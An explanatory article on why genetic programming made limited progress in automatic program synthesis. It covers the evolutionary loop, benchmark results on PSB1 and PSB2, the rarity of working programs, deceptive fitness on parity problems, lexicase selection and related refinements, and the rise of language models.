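# Why genetic programming stalled and how learned models overtook it in the automatic discovery of programs

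## What are program synthesis and genetic programming?

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a program that meets a given specification, such as a few example inputs with their correct outputs. Artificial intelligence researchers have worked on it since the 1950s. One branch, genetic programming (GP), maintains a population of programs, varies them at random and keeps those that score best. More recently, large language models, which learn to write code from code that people wrote, have taken over much of this work, either on their own or as part of an evolutionary search.

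### Specification, program space and search method

A compiler also produces code from a description, but it translates a complete program by fixed rules. *Program Synthesis* (Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, 2017) identifies search as the difference, since a synthesizer typically has to look through a space of possible programs for one that fits the user's constraints. *Introduction to Program Synthesis* (Solar-Lezama) adds that the user should have some control over which programs the synthesizer considers. *Dimensions in Program Synthesis* (Gulwani) lists three things to choose when building a synthesizer: the expression of user intent (the specification), the space of programs and the search technique.

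The specification can be a logical formula relating inputs to outputs, a description in English, a program with holes to fill in, or a set of input-output examples. Formulas are precise, but writing a complete one is often as hard as writing the program. Examples are easy to supply but very ambiguous. FlashFill, a Microsoft Excel feature that learns text transformations from examples, may have millions of programs in its search space that turn "John Smith" into "Smith, J.", and most of them would change the next name in a way the user didn't want. GP usually works from examples, which serve as both the specification and the tests.

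The space of programs grows exponentially with program length. In a toy language with three operators (+, − and ×) and two possible leaves (x and 1), a program with n operators has n + 1 leaves, so there are Cₙ · 3ⁿ · 2ⁿ⁺¹ such programs, where Cₙ, the nth Catalan number, counts the ways of nesting the operators. That makes 12 programs with one operator, 144 with two and about two trillion with ten. For real code, the space can be far too large to search. Gulwani and colleagues report that the best superoptimizer of the time (a tool that searches for a shorter version of a given piece of code) could explore a space of 10⁷⁹ programs, while finding an expert's implementation of the MD5 hash function would mean exploring 10⁵⁹⁴³. One remedy is a domain-specific language, a small language for one kind of task, which shrinks the space but excludes every program it cannot express.

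A synthesizer can search for a program by enumerating candidates in order of size, reasoning backwards from the required output, using a constraint solver, or sampling programs at random and improving on the better ones. GP is a method of the last kind.

### The genetic programming loop

John Koza's 1992 book *Genetic Programming* gave the field its standard form. *Minimalist Genetic Programming* (Trujillo, 2026) identifies two main ideas in his work. The first is that many learning problems are problems of finding a program, so one may as well search the space of programs directly. The second is that evolution is a workable way to search it. In Koza's version, each program is a tree whose inner nodes are functions such as + or ×, and whose leaves, called terminals, are input variables and constants. The programming language Lisp uses prefix notation, which puts the function first, so x +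 1 becomes (+ x 1).

The user picks the functions and terminals and writes a fitness function, which gives each program a score, often its total error on the tests. The system then does the rest:

1. It creates a population of random programs. For each one it draws a function or a terminal for the root, then fills in the arguments of every function in the same way, until all branches end in terminals.
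2. It runs every program on every test and computes the fitness.
3. It selects parents. In tournament selection, the most common method, it draws a few programs at random and takes the best of them. Weak programs still get through now and then, which helps to keep the population varied.
4. It makes children. Subtree crossover cuts a random subtree out of a copy of one parent and puts a random subtree of the other parent in its place. Mutation replaces a random subtree with a newly generated one. Reproduction copies a program unchanged.
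5. The children form the next generation, and the system returns to step 2, until some program is good enough or the generations run out.

Classic genetic programming creates most new programs by crossover. *Example of a Run of Genetic Programming* (Genetic Programming Inc., 2003) gives typical shares of about 90% for crossover, 8% for reproduction, 1% for mutation and 1% for operations that change how a program is divided into subroutines. Because crossover can put any subtree anywhere, every function has to accept whatever any other function returns. This is why GP systems use "protected" division, which returns 1 when the divisor is zero instead of crashing.

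### One generation by hand

Suppose the target is x² + x, and the system is given only the inputs −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and their outputs, 2, 0, 0, 2 and 6. Fitness is the sum of the absolute errors, so lower is better. The first generation consists of four random programs.

| Program | Outputs | Absolute errors | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+ x 1) | −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 3, 0, 1, 0, 3 | 7 |
| (* x x) | 4, 1, 0, 1, 4 | 2, 1, 0, 1, 2 | 6 |
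| (+ x x) | −4, −2, 0, 2, 4 | 6, 2, 0, 0, 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0, 2, 2, 0, 4 | 8 |

The system holds two tournaments of two programs each. In one, (+ x 1) beats (+ x x); in the other, (* x x) beats the constant 2. The winners become parents. Crossover picks the leaf 1 in (+ x 1) and the root of (* x x), then replaces the leaf with the whole second tree. The child is (+ x (* x x)), which is x² + x. Its total error is 0, so the run ends.

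This took some luck. Each parent has three nodes, so there are nine ways to pick one node from each, and only one gives the correct program. Another gives a copy of (* x x) with error 6, three give children with error 7, and four give children with error 10, which is worse than either parent. The parents' scores can't be used to identify the correct crossover in advance. Mutation is no safer. For example, replacing the constant 2 with the random subtree (− x x), which always equals 0, raises the error from 8 to 10.

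*Example of a Run of Genetic Programming* walks through a similar case, which it calls contrived, where the target is x² + x + 1 and a solution appears after one generation. Real populations contain thousands or millions of programs. *Expressive Genetic Programming*, a conference tutorial by Spector and McPhee (2017), describes a somewhat more realistic run. The target was x³ − 0.2, and the population held 1,000 programs built from four arithmetic functions, x and the constant 0.1. By generation 5 the best program simplified to x³ − 0.1x − 0.1, which is close to the target. The best program of generation 12 had 51 symbols, including subtrees such as 0.1 − 0.1 that equal zero. Generation 22 produced an exact solution with nine symbols.

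That run scored about 23,000 programs. The counting formula above, adjusted for four functions, gives only about 120,000 programs of nine symbols or fewer, and several of them compute x³ − 0.2. Plain enumeration would also have solved this problem, possibly sooner. Toy examples show how the loop works, but they are poor evidence that evolution searches well, which has to be judged on targets too long to enumerate.

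### Origins and representations

*TinyverseGP* (Kalkreuth, Olivetti de França et al., 2025) credits Nichael Cramer with introducing GP and Koza with popularising it. Cramer's 1985 paper evolved small programs that multiply numbers. According to the annotated bibliography that Langdon maintains, Cramer first wrote programs as lists of statements, had problems with crossover, and switched to a tree-shaped language in which crossover could exchange whole subtrees.

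Trees remained the standard, but researchers have tried many other ways to write down an evolving program. The target x² + x shows the main ones:

- A tree stores it as (+ x (* x x)).
- Push, a language that Lee Spector and colleagues designed for GP, keeps data on stacks, one for each data type, and the program is a plain sequence: in1 in1 integer_mult in1 integer_add, where in1 puts the input on the stack and each later instruction takes its arguments from the top.
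- Grammar-guided GP uses the rules of a formal grammar to constrain what the search can build, so that every candidate is valid code in, say, Python: return x*x + x.
- Linear GP evolves a list of simple instructions, much like machine code: first r = x * x, then r = r + x.

Programs can also be represented as graphs, which let a program use one intermediate result in several places. Push has been the most popular choice for general programming tasks. *Recent Developments in Program Synthesis with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sobania, Schweim and Rothlauf, 2021) reviewed 54 papers that used a common set of beginners' programming problems. Of these, 37 were on stack-based systems (mostly Push), 12 on grammar-guided GP and 5 on linear GP.

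Part of Push's appeal is that random edits rarely produce a program that fails to run. Its syntax leaves almost nothing to get wrong, and the interpreter skips any instruction that has too few values on its stack. Push also has loops, conditionals and recursion. The four-symbol program 1 8 exec_do*range integer_mult computes 8 factorial (40,320). A tree of arithmetic functions could not compute the factorial of an arbitrary input. But Spector and McPhee warn that a language may be able to express a computation that evolution will never find in practice.

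### Gradient descent, neural networks and language models

GP changes a program, runs it and checks whether the score improved. Gradient descent needs fewer guesses when the search is over continuous numbers. It computes the slope of the error with respect to each number, then moves all of them slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

Take the same five examples, and suppose a person has already decided that the answer has the form ax² + bx. Start with a = 0 and b = 0. The sum of squared errors is 44, and its slopes are −68 for a and −20 for b, so both numbers should go up, a faster than b. A step of 0.01 times the slope gives a = 0.68 and b = 0.2, and the error falls to about 9.9. More steps bring both numbers towards 1. No guess was wasted, but the form of the answer came from the person. Between a program that adds and a program that multiplies there is no slope to follow, and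 Trujillo notes that evolutionary methods are particularly useful where gradients are not available. (Researchers have tried to get round this by making program execution itself smooth.)

A neural network is a function made of many layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple non-linear step. Its behaviour depends on the weights, and gradient descent sets them. A large language model is a very large neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in enormous amounts of text, including source code. To write a program, the model produces a likely next token, appends it to the text and repeats.

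Sobania and colleagues gave GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020 and did not build specifically for programming, a one-line description of a Python function that calculates the average of a list of numbers. GPT-3 wrote a loop that adds up the numbers and then divided the total by the length of the list. The code was correct once its line breaks and indentation were restored. Sobania and colleagues also point out that "average" could also mean the geometric or harmonic mean, so English descriptions can be ambiguous, just as examples can.

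That exchange involved no test and no population. The model gave the usual way of averaging a list a high probability from the start. A generator's *prior over programs* is the probability it gives each program before any test. GP also has a prior, because its tree-building procedure makes some initial programs more likely than others. But that prior reflects the chosen functions and size limits, and contains no information about how people solve problems.

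### What would count as a stall

GP research continued. Sobania and colleagues counted 4 papers in 2015 that used or defined the beginners' problem set, and 14 in 2020. The claim that GP stalled means that the programs it could find from scratch did not become much longer or more varied. The kind of program matters as much as the length. A sorting routine of thirty symbols is a different achievement from a formula of the same length, because it needs loops and has to work on lists of any length.

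The success rate is the share of independent runs that end in a fully correct program or, for a language model, the share of independent samples that are fully correct. In much of the GP literature, a problem counts as "solved" if a single run succeeded, so a "solved" problem may have a success rate of only one or two per cent.

The success rate also affects how much computation GP needs. The work in one GP run is roughly the population size times the number of generations, the number of tests and the average program length. If a run succeeds with probability p, a user needs 1/p runs on average, so a 2% success rate means fifty times the computation of a single run. Learned models overtook GP to the extent that they produce larger or more varied programs, or correct programs more often, with an amount of computation people will accept.

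Such comparisons need care. A language model usually receives a description in English, often with examples, while a GP system typically gets only examples. GP also starts every run from scratch, whereas a language model has already been through a very expensive training run, whose cost is spread over all its later uses. A price per solved problem that leaves out training can be a fair measure for a user choosing between two tools, but it understates what it cost to build the cheaper one.

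## How far did genetic programming get?

GP had its best-known successes in engineering and science. *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (Koza, 2010) lists 76 results that met at least one of eight criteria for being human-competitive. These criteria include matching or improving on a patented invention, deserving publication as new science regardless of how the result was produced, and performing competitively in a regulated contest against people or human-written programs. Of the 76 results, 31 did the same job as a patented invention, infringed a patent, or were themselves patentable.

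Some of the criteria are stricter than others. An evolved rule for cellular automata (grids of simple cells that all update together) beat every human-written rule then known for the task. An evolved football-playing program made the list by finishing in the middle of a field of 34 human-written programs. Koza also co-wrote many of the listed results and sponsors the field's annual awards for such work, according to SIGEVolution's *Volume 18, Issue 3*. The patents are better evidence because patent offices had accepted those inventions without any reference to GP.

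### Circuits, lenses, formulas and repairs

One of the 76 results is a low-pass filter, a circuit that lets slow signals through and blocks fast ones. Each program in the population was a set of instructions for building a circuit. It started from something simple, often a single wire, and inserted components, split connections or joined distant points. The system followed the instructions, simulated the finished circuit and scored its behaviour. The best circuit in the first generation had a single capacitor, which already filtered the signal a little. The best of the run was a ladder of seven rungs, the type of design that George Campbell patented in 1917. A run that designed lenses progressed similarly, from one lens that roughly focused the light to a four-lens system that infringes a 1940 patent.

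Koza points out that these runs needed little expertise. For lenses, the building blocks came straight from the standard format opticians use to write down a design, and nobody gave the system rules of thumb about optics. Most of the results that matched a patented invention did so with a new design. But these problems suited GP well, because each had a good simulator and a design with one useful part scored better than a design with none, so evolution could add parts gradually.

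Symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of data, has the same advantage, because a formula that is slightly wrong can still be useful. Koza's list includes a 2009 project in which Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson recovered natural laws from experimental data. Popular symbolic regression tools such as PySR and Operon still use GP.

The list also includes automatic software repair, for which Stephanie Forrest and colleagues won a gold award in 2009. Repair is easier than writing a program from scratch because evolution starts with human-written code that mostly works. Newer applications include rules for scheduling, routing and allocating resources, which Mengjie Zhang of Victoria University of Wellington describes in the evolutionary computation newsletter SIGEVolution, *Volume 19, Issue 1* (2026).

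### Was this automatic programming?

In the view Koza set out in his 1992 book, finding a filter, a formula or a sorting routine is a search for a program, so all three count equally as successes for automatic programming. By the late 2010s, some leading GP researchers disagreed. They argued that most of the field's successes had not come from automatic programming (generating software from a description of what it should do) and that the field had mostly worked on other problems.

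O'Neill and Fagan (2018) write in *The Elephant in the Room* that they set out to work on automatic programming but "got distracted by success" in applications such as mobile networks, finance and engineering design. They urge the field to return to its original problem and use whatever methods solve it, including those from outside genetic programming.

Koza's list mostly supports the critics. Most entries are designs, formulas or controllers, though some are algorithms, including several for quantum computers and a solver for the Rush Hour sliding puzzle. Even the list's sorting network is a fixed sequence of 16 steps for sorting exactly seven items. Ordinary software has to handle inputs of varying length, mix text with numbers, and repeat steps until some condition holds. For a long time GP researchers had no common way to measure progress on programs like that.

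### Two sets of programming problems

Helmuth and Spector introduced a suite of 29 beginners' problems, now called PSB1, in *General Program Synthesis Benchmark Suite* (2015). They took 23 from an interactive textbook and six from a collection of student exercises. The papers that Sobania and colleagues surveyed used this suite, and *Choose Your Programming Copilot* (2021) credits it with reviving this line of GP research. One task, Replace Space with Newline, asks for a program that prints a text with each space replaced by a line break and returns the number of other characters. Given "to be", it should print the two words on separate lines and return 4. A program counts as a solution only if it passes every training test and then every test in a larger set that the search never used.

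By 2021, PushGP, the GP system that evolves Push programs, was doing so well on some of these problems that they were no longer much use for comparing methods. *PSB2* (Helmuth and Kelly, 2021) therefore introduced 25 harder problems, drawn from coding-challenge websites and university homework. In Camel Case, for example, the program must turn "camel-case example-test-string" into "camelCase exampleTestString".

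| | PSB1 | PSB2 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 29 | 25 |
| Solved in PushGP's first published runs | 22 | 13 |
| Average successes per 100 runs at first | 23 | 10 |
| Solved by PushGP by about 2022 | 25 | 17 |
| Shortest solutions found in the first runs | 4 to 52 instructions | 9 to 33 instructions |

The figure of 17 adds four problems that PushGP solved with a different method of choosing parents. Exploratory runs with other settings solved an eighteenth. Helmuth and Kelly excluded from PSB2 every problem that PushGP solved in more than 60% of runs, so the lower totals there don't mean that GP got worse.

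These results are much better evidence than the previous section's toy formulas that evolution can search. The easiest PSB1 problem, Number IO, asks for the sum of an integer and a decimal number. Its shortest solution has five instructions, chosen from a set of 50. Helmuth and Spector calculate that searching all programs of that length would take over 7 billion evaluations. A PushGP run used at most 5 million, and 98 of 100 runs succeeded. The shortest solution to Replace Space with Newline has nine instructions from a set of 135, which allows more than 10¹⁹ programs of that length. PushGP solved it in 51 of 100 runs.

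The runs had some human help. Helmuth and Spector gave the system every instruction for the relevant data types, not just the ones a solution needs, but they also supplied useful constants, such as the table of letter values for a problem about Scrabble scores. They also had to improve some scoring functions. On X-Word Lines, which asks for a text with a fixed number of words per line, PushGP found no solution when fitness measured only how much the output differed from the correct text. It succeeded in 8 runs out of 100 after Helmuth and Spector added separate scores for the number of line breaks and the number of words on each line.

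### More reliable, but not much further

Between 2015 and 2021, PushGP became much more reliable on problems it could already solve. Helmuth and Kelly report that its successes rose from 16 runs in 100 to 97 on Vector Average, which asks for the mean of a list, and from 8 to 91 on X-Word Lines. Its average success rate on PSB1 rose from 23% to 42%, but the number of problems it had ever solved rose only from 22 to 25.

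Other GP systems solved one more problem. In their survey, Sobania and colleagues found published solutions to 26 of the 29 problems. These included Pig Latin, but only grammar-guided systems had solved it, in at most 5% of runs. Only one paper reported solving String Differences, with a success rate of 1%. On 15 of the 29 problems, the median success rate across papers was below 10%. These figures may be too high, since some papers checked solutions only on the training tests.

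Three problems had resisted every GP system in the survey:

- Collatz Numbers starts from a whole number, halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. The program must return the number of terms. Starting from 6, the sequence is 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, so the answer is 9.
- Wallis Pi asks for the product of the first n terms of 2/3 × 4/3 × 4/5 × 6/5 and so on, which approaches π/4.
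- Word Stats asks for the number of words of each length in a file, the number of sentences and the average sentence length.

A competent programmer could write the Collatz program in a few lines. Helmuth and Kelly mention that a hill climber, which repeatedly edits a single program instead of breeding a population, solved it using only examples.

The unsolved problems in PSB2 are just as ordinary. In the first runs on the benchmark, PushGP never solved Shopping List, which applies a percentage discount to each price and adds up the results, or Vector Distance, which finds the straight-line distance between two points. It solved Camel Case, which reformats a short string, once in 100 runs. At the reported average of 95 seconds per generation, 100 full runs of 300 generations take about 33 days of computing time, which is a lot for such a small task. The figure is rough because the machines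 varied.

The programs did not get longer either. Among the shortest solutions listed for each PSB1 problem, the longest has 52 instructions. It solves Grade, which compares a student's mark with four thresholds and prints the matching letter. That takes several similar comparisons but no loop. The equivalent maximum for PSB2 is 33 instructions. The choice of problems partly explains this, since none required a program of 500 instructions. But PushGP failed on many problems that need only short programs, so there is little reason to think it would have done better on problems that need longer ones.

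In their 2026 retrospective in SIGEVolution, the creators of PSB1 agree that GP still struggles with larger and more complex programs. By their count, 26 PSB1 problems have been solved, the same number as in the 2021 survey. They think larger software will require better ways to evolve modular programs like those people write. They still see GP as useful for tasks that are easier to specify by examples than in English, and for unsolved problems whose solutions look so unlike human code that a language model is unlikely to write them. Both uses are plausible, but the retrospective gives no example of GP succeeding where a language model failed.

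### Evolution with much more computing power

Koza had noticed that GP's results grew more intricate as computers got faster, and expected this to continue. The benchmark runs were fairly small, each allowed at most 60 million program executions, so perhaps GP needed more computation. Two projects at Google used far more, though on machine-learning algorithms rather than everyday software.

AutoML-Zero, which Esteban Real and colleagues published in 2020, evolved learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations. Each candidate had one part that set up the memory, one that made a prediction, and one that updated the memory after each training example. All three parts started empty, and mutation filled them with operations such as adding two vectors or multiplying a matrix by a vector. The search ran on thousands of processor cores. It rediscovered small neural networks trained by gradient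 descent, and on simplified image-recognition tasks it added refinements researchers already knew, such as averaging the weights over time.

This is an impressive result for a search that began with empty programs, and it goes well beyond adding up a shopping list. But people had divided the algorithm into its three parts and written the loop that fed it training examples. Evolution only had to fill each part with instructions that run once, in order, so it did not have to invent a loop like the one Collatz Numbers needs.

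The other project produced Lion, an optimiser that Xiangning Chen and colleagues published in 2023. An optimiser is the rule that turns the slopes of the error into changes to a neural network's weights. The search started from AdamW, a standard optimiser designed by people, rather than from nothing, and used about 3,000 days of computing time on TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. The evolved program contained many statements that had little or no effect, which the researchers removed before rearranging the rest.

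The resulting rule, Lion, keeps a running average m of past slopes for each weight. Given a new slope g, it computes 0.9m + 0.1g and uses only the sign of the result, moving the weight down by a fixed step if the sign is positive and up by the same step if it is negative. It then replaces m with 0.99m + 0.01g. (It also shrinks the weights slightly, as AdamW does.) Lion needs less memory than AdamW, which keeps two running averages per weight, and it matched or beat AdamW on many of the tasks the researchers tried. The evolutionary search did find a useful new algorithm, but one only a few lines long. Much of the computation went into scoring the candidates, since each had to train a small neural network before it could be judged.

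## Why do test scores guide the search so poorly?

Test scores rarely reflect partial progress on ordinary programming tasks as well as they do in circuit design. Fully correct programs are very rare, and an incorrect program's score often doesn't indicate how close it is to a correct one.

### How rare are working programs?

The number of possible programs grows exponentially with length, but so does the number of correct ones, since there are many ways to pad a short solution with code that does nothing. In *Boolean Functions Fitness Spaces*, Langdon and Poli (1998) compared the two for programs built from AND, OR, NAND and NOR. They ran every short program, and ten million random programs at each greater length. For each of the 256 functions of three true-or-false inputs, the share of programs that compute it settled to a roughly constant value once programs passed some minimum length,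 and for hard functions that value was tiny. Allowing longer programs therefore adds solutions without making them easier to find by chance.

Stimpson (2011), in *Toward Measuring the Scaling of Genetic Programming*, calls this share the density of working programs, D, and measured how many generations evolution needs at different densities. One of the test systems evolved programs of five statements that sort a list, in a population of 20. Adding variables made the task harder, because a statement could then refer to more wrong things. To estimate D, Stimpson generated random programs and counted how many could already sort. The median number of generations, G, came out roughly proportional to one over the square root of the density:

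G ≈ K/√D, with K around 10 for this system.

With two variables, about one random program in 760 could sort, and evolution took 242 generations. With 20 variables, one in 470,000 could sort, and evolution took 10,580 generations. The density of sorting programs, D, fell by a factor of about 620, while the number of generations rose by a factor of 44. Scaling as 1/√D would have given a rise of only about 25, so Stimpson describes the scaling as slightly worse than 1/√D.

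Suppose the density of working programs falls from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹², making them a million times rarer. With K = 10, G rises from 10,000 generations to 10 million, or about 1,000 times more. Random sampling would need a million times more attempts, so evolution has a real advantage. But the number of generations still grows exponentially with the number of statements a problem requires. If each extra statement makes working programs ten times rarer, ten extra statements multiply the number of generations by 100,000.

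Evolution's advantage over random sampling also appears only on harder tasks. On the two-variable task, evolution typically tried 4,840 programs (242 generations of 20) before succeeding, whereas random sampling has an even chance of success within about 530. With 20 variables, evolution needed about 212,000 programs and random sampling about 330,000. In a lower-level language, where only one program in 31 million could sort, evolution was about 30 times more efficient than random sampling.

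Stimpson extrapolates to a language with ten possible statements, assuming that the number of working programs is the square root of the number of all programs. A problem that needs 20 statements then takes about 10⁵ generations, one that needs 40 takes 10¹⁰, and one that needs 160 takes 10⁴⁰, which no hardware could manage. A competent programmer can write 160 statements in a day or two. The assumption is a rough guess, and the 1/√D relation between generations and the density of working programs comes from only two small systems (the other, discussed below, computed parity). The relation also failed when Stimpson varied only the permitted program length. Density kept rising as programs got longer, but beyond some length the number of generations rose too.

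### When rarity matters and when it doesn't

Evolution can succeed even when the density of correct candidates is low. In another of Stimpson's systems, a candidate was a list of ten numbers from 1 to 2,000, and its score was the count of numbers equal to 2,000. Only one candidate in 10³³ was correct, yet evolution typically found it in about 270,000 generations. Under the 1/√D relation, it would have taken more than 10¹⁷. The problem was easy because the search could get one number right at a time, and each success raised the score.

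In the opposite case, the search had to find only two numbers from 0 to 6. There were 49 candidates, two of them correct, so random guessing would succeed in about 25 tries. But the score depended on the two numbers in combination, and a mutation could change only one of them. Once the whole population had reached a score of 6 (a correct candidate scored 8), changing either number alone made a candidate worse. About a third of the runs got stuck, and Stimpson let one continue for 100 million generations before giving up.

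In *Scalability of Genetic Programming and Probabilistic Incremental Program Evolution*, Ondas, Pelikan and Sastry made a similar comparison with program trees. In their ORDER problem, each leaf is a positive or negative version of a numbered symbol, and a tree scores one point for each symbol whose positive version appears before any negative version. As the problem grew from 5 symbols to 100, the number of programs GP had to evaluate grew only as a low-order polynomial.

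Their TRAP problem uses the same trees but scores the symbols in groups. In their illustration, a group of four earns 0.75 with no positive symbols, 0.5 with one, 0.25 with two, 0 with three and 1 with all four. Every step towards the solution except the last lowers the score. Such a score is deceptive because selection removes the programs closest to a solution. On TRAP the number of evaluations grew exponentially, although the largest instance had only 33 symbols.

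The runs behind this result used crossover without mutation, so they tested only one of GP's variation operators. They also used groups of three with a setting that, going by the printed formula, gives every incomplete group a score of zero. If so, the experiment tested GP with no partial credit rather than with misleading partial credit. Either way, GP scaled badly when it had to get several parts right together.

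Deception can arise in real programming tasks without anyone designing it. One of Stimpson's sorting languages needed five statements to build a loop, but had a single statement that compared two items and swapped them if they were out of order. That statement improves a list slightly on average, even outside a loop. A mutation that replaced a nearly working loop with a compare-and-swap could therefore raise the score. Stimpson offers this as a possible explanation for why evolution in that language, with two variables, tried about 600,000 programs, more than twice as many as random sampling would typically need.

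### Parity and the multiplexer

In the n-bit parity problem, a program must determine whether the number of 1s among its n input bits is even. Any program that ignores one of the inputs passes exactly half of the tests. The tests form pairs that differ only in the ignored input. The correct answer is different for the two tests in each pair, but the program gives the same answer to both, so it gets one right and one wrong. A program that computes the parity of five inputs out of six is one operation away from the solution, but it scores 32 out of 64, the same as a program that always answers "yes".

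Langdon and Poli found that 90% of random programs score exactly 32 on the six-bit parity problem. In samples of ten million programs at each length, no program scored higher than 37. When Langdon and Poli added XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, scores spread out more and complete solutions became common enough to measure. But XOR is itself two-bit parity, so adding it supplies a good part of the answer.

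*Why "Building Blocks" Don't Work on Parity Problems* (Langdon and Poli, 1998) showed that test scores give no guidance when the search builds parity programs from only XOR and the inputs. In such a program, repeated inputs cancel in pairs, so it computes the parity of the inputs that appear an odd number of times. If that leaves out even one input, the program gets exactly half the test cases right. Every program is therefore either a complete solution or no better than a constant, so selection has no partial solutions to favor. Complete solutions also become exponentially rarer as the number of inputs grows.

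Partial credit is more informative on the 11-bit multiplexer. Three address bits pick out one of eight data bits, and the program must return that bit. A program that always returns the first data bit is right whenever the address points to it, and half the time otherwise, so it passes 1,152 of the 2,048 tests, while a constant passes 1,024. The programs that always return one of the other seven data bits also score 1,152, even though each of the eight contains something different that a solution needs.

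*Behavioral Program Synthesis* (Krawiec, Swan and O'Reilly, 2015) calls this loss of information the evaluation bottleneck. GP runs a program on 2,048 tests and adds up the results into one number between 0 and 2,048. That gives about 11 bits of information per candidate, for a search over some 7 × 10¹⁷ programs of the smallest size that could work. Because the total treats all tests alike, evolution also tends to find programs that pass the easiest tests first, and these may not lead to a full solution.

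### Choosing parents one test at a time

Lexicase selection tackles the bottleneck by never adding up the results. Helmuth, Spector and Matheson (2014), in *Solving Uncompromising Problems with Lexicase Selection*, argue that it suits problems where a solution has to do as well as possible on every test, which includes most programming tasks. To choose one parent:

1. Put the whole population in a pool and shuffle the tests.
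2. Take the next test and keep only the programs with the lowest error on it among those still in the pool.
3. If one program is left, it becomes the parent. Otherwise go back to step 2, and if the tests run out, pick one of the remaining programs at random.

The system reshuffles the tests for every parent. Suppose the target is the absolute value of x, the tests are −4, 1 and 6, and the population contains four programs. The table compares lexicase selection with tournaments between two different programs drawn at random.

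| Program | Error on −4 | Error on 1 | Error on 6 | Total error | Chance in a tournament | Chance with lexicase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| −x | 0 | 2 | 12 | 14 | 0 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1/3 | 0 |

If the test with input 1 or 6 comes first, x wins immediately. If −4 comes first, −x and the constant 4 both remain, and then −x wins if the next input is 1, while 4 wins if it is 6. A solution such as "if x < 0 then −x, else x" needs both x and −x. Tournaments mostly choose the two constants, which have the lowest total errors, and never choose −x.

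In PushGP's first runs on the PSB1 problems, replacing tournaments with lexicase selection raised the number of problems solved from 13 to 22, and the number of successful runs on Replace Space with Newline from 8 in 100 to 51 in 100. Neither method solved Collatz Numbers or Word Stats. Lexicase selection can preserve a program that does part of a task well, but only if the population produces such a program and some test reveals it.

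*A Comprehensive Survey on Lexicase Selection* (Geiger, Schweim et al., 2026) reviews almost 300 papers and attributes the method's success to more varied populations and to the survival of specialists, programs that do unusually well on a few tests. Lexicase selection is slower than tournament selection, and in the worst case its running time grows with the square of the population size, though the pool of candidates usually shrinks long before the tests run out.

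Several variants of lexicase selection address other weaknesses. When errors are continuous numbers, exact ties are rare, so the first test usually decides which program is selected. Epsilon-lexicase selection therefore keeps every program within a small margin of the best. Batch-lexicase selection compares average errors on small groups of tests, which makes solutions more likely to work on new inputs. In the first PSB1 runs, standard lexicase selection found 14 programs that passed every training test for Super Anagrams, but all 14 failed on unseen tests.

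### Using fewer tests per generation

Down-sampling tests each generation on a different random subset of the examples. With a tenth of the tests, the system can evaluate ten times as many candidates with the same computation, and Geiger and colleagues report that most of the benefit comes from these extra candidates. But the subset used to choose parents may omit the one test on which a specialist excels. Informed down-sampling reduces this risk by measuring how differently the current programs perform on the tests, then picking a subset on which they differ.

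*Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (2023) found that at least one form of down-sampling significantly improved success on five of six programming problems, with both lexicase and tournament selection. For symbolic regression, *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?* (2025) recommends going back to tournaments because, with down-sampling, they performed about as well as epsilon-lexicase selection and ran considerably faster. This is weaker evidence about programs that have to handle distinct cases, because in symbolic regression a nearly correct formula has a small error on most tests.

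Down-sampling makes each attempt take less computation, which helps most when the search is already close to succeeding. By Stimpson's relation, running ten times as many generations would compensate for solutions being a hundred times rarer. In the hypothetical language where each extra statement makes solutions ten times rarer, two extra statements would have that effect.

### Using more of a program's behaviour

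Semantic GP changes how the system makes children. It treats a program's semantics as the full list of its outputs on the tests, and designs crossover to have a predictable effect on that list. For true-or-false problems, one such operator takes parents p₁ and p₂, generates a random program r and builds the child

(p₁ AND r) OR (p₂ AND NOT r).

The child gives parent p₁'s answer wherever r is true and parent p₂'s elsewhere. It therefore passes every test that both parents pass, which ordinary subtree crossover can't guarantee. But the child contains both parents in full, so if they are the same size, it is more than twice as long as either. After 20 generations without simplification, the programs are over a million times longer. On inputs outside the tests, the choice between the parents is arbitrary.

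Behavioural GP evaluates a program's intermediate steps as well as its output. For example, a program meant to return the median of a list might sort the list correctly but return the wrong item. Its outputs may be useless even though most of the work is done. Krawiec and colleagues record the intermediate values that each program computes on every test, then train a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions) to predict the correct answer from those values. If a small tree predicts well, the program has computed something relevant. The tree's size and accuracy become extra scores, and an archive stores the pieces of code that produced the values used in the tree, so that mutation can insert them into other programs.

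On 35 benchmarks, this system had the best average rank for success rate among six methods, at 2.43. Ordinary GP ranked 3.86 with the same population of 100 and 3.10 with a population ten times larger. Two reduced versions of the system, one of them without the archive, ranked between these, at 3.36 and 3.43. Reusing code seems to have mattered at least as much as the better scores, though average ranks don't show how many more runs succeeded. These benchmarks used expression trees, where every test produces the same sequence of steps. In programs with loops, the sequences differ in length and no longer line up, so the method is harder to apply to everyday software.

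### Reusable subroutines

Subroutines could in principle make solutions less rare, because defining a useful operation once and calling it several times makes the shortest solution shorter. Stimpson tried this on parity, allowing up to four subroutines. With XOR available, the median time to find a perfect five-bit program fell only from 36 generations to 32, and the four-bit median rose from 5 to 6. Without XOR, a subroutine could usefully define it, but Stimpson measured only how long evolution took to pass 11 of the 16 four-bit tests in that case. Subroutines made this slower in one language (66.5 generations against 53 without them) and slightly faster in another (30 against 34). These problems may be too small for reuse to help much. A subroutine that computes XOR also doesn't improve the parity score until the rest of the program uses it correctly.

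Another approach is to build subroutines out of code that selection has already favoured. Parent, Nowe and Defaweux (2005) looked for pairs of neighbouring symbols that were common in ten good programs and replaced each pair with a new symbol that crossover could not split. Their system evolved parity programs for up to ten inputs.

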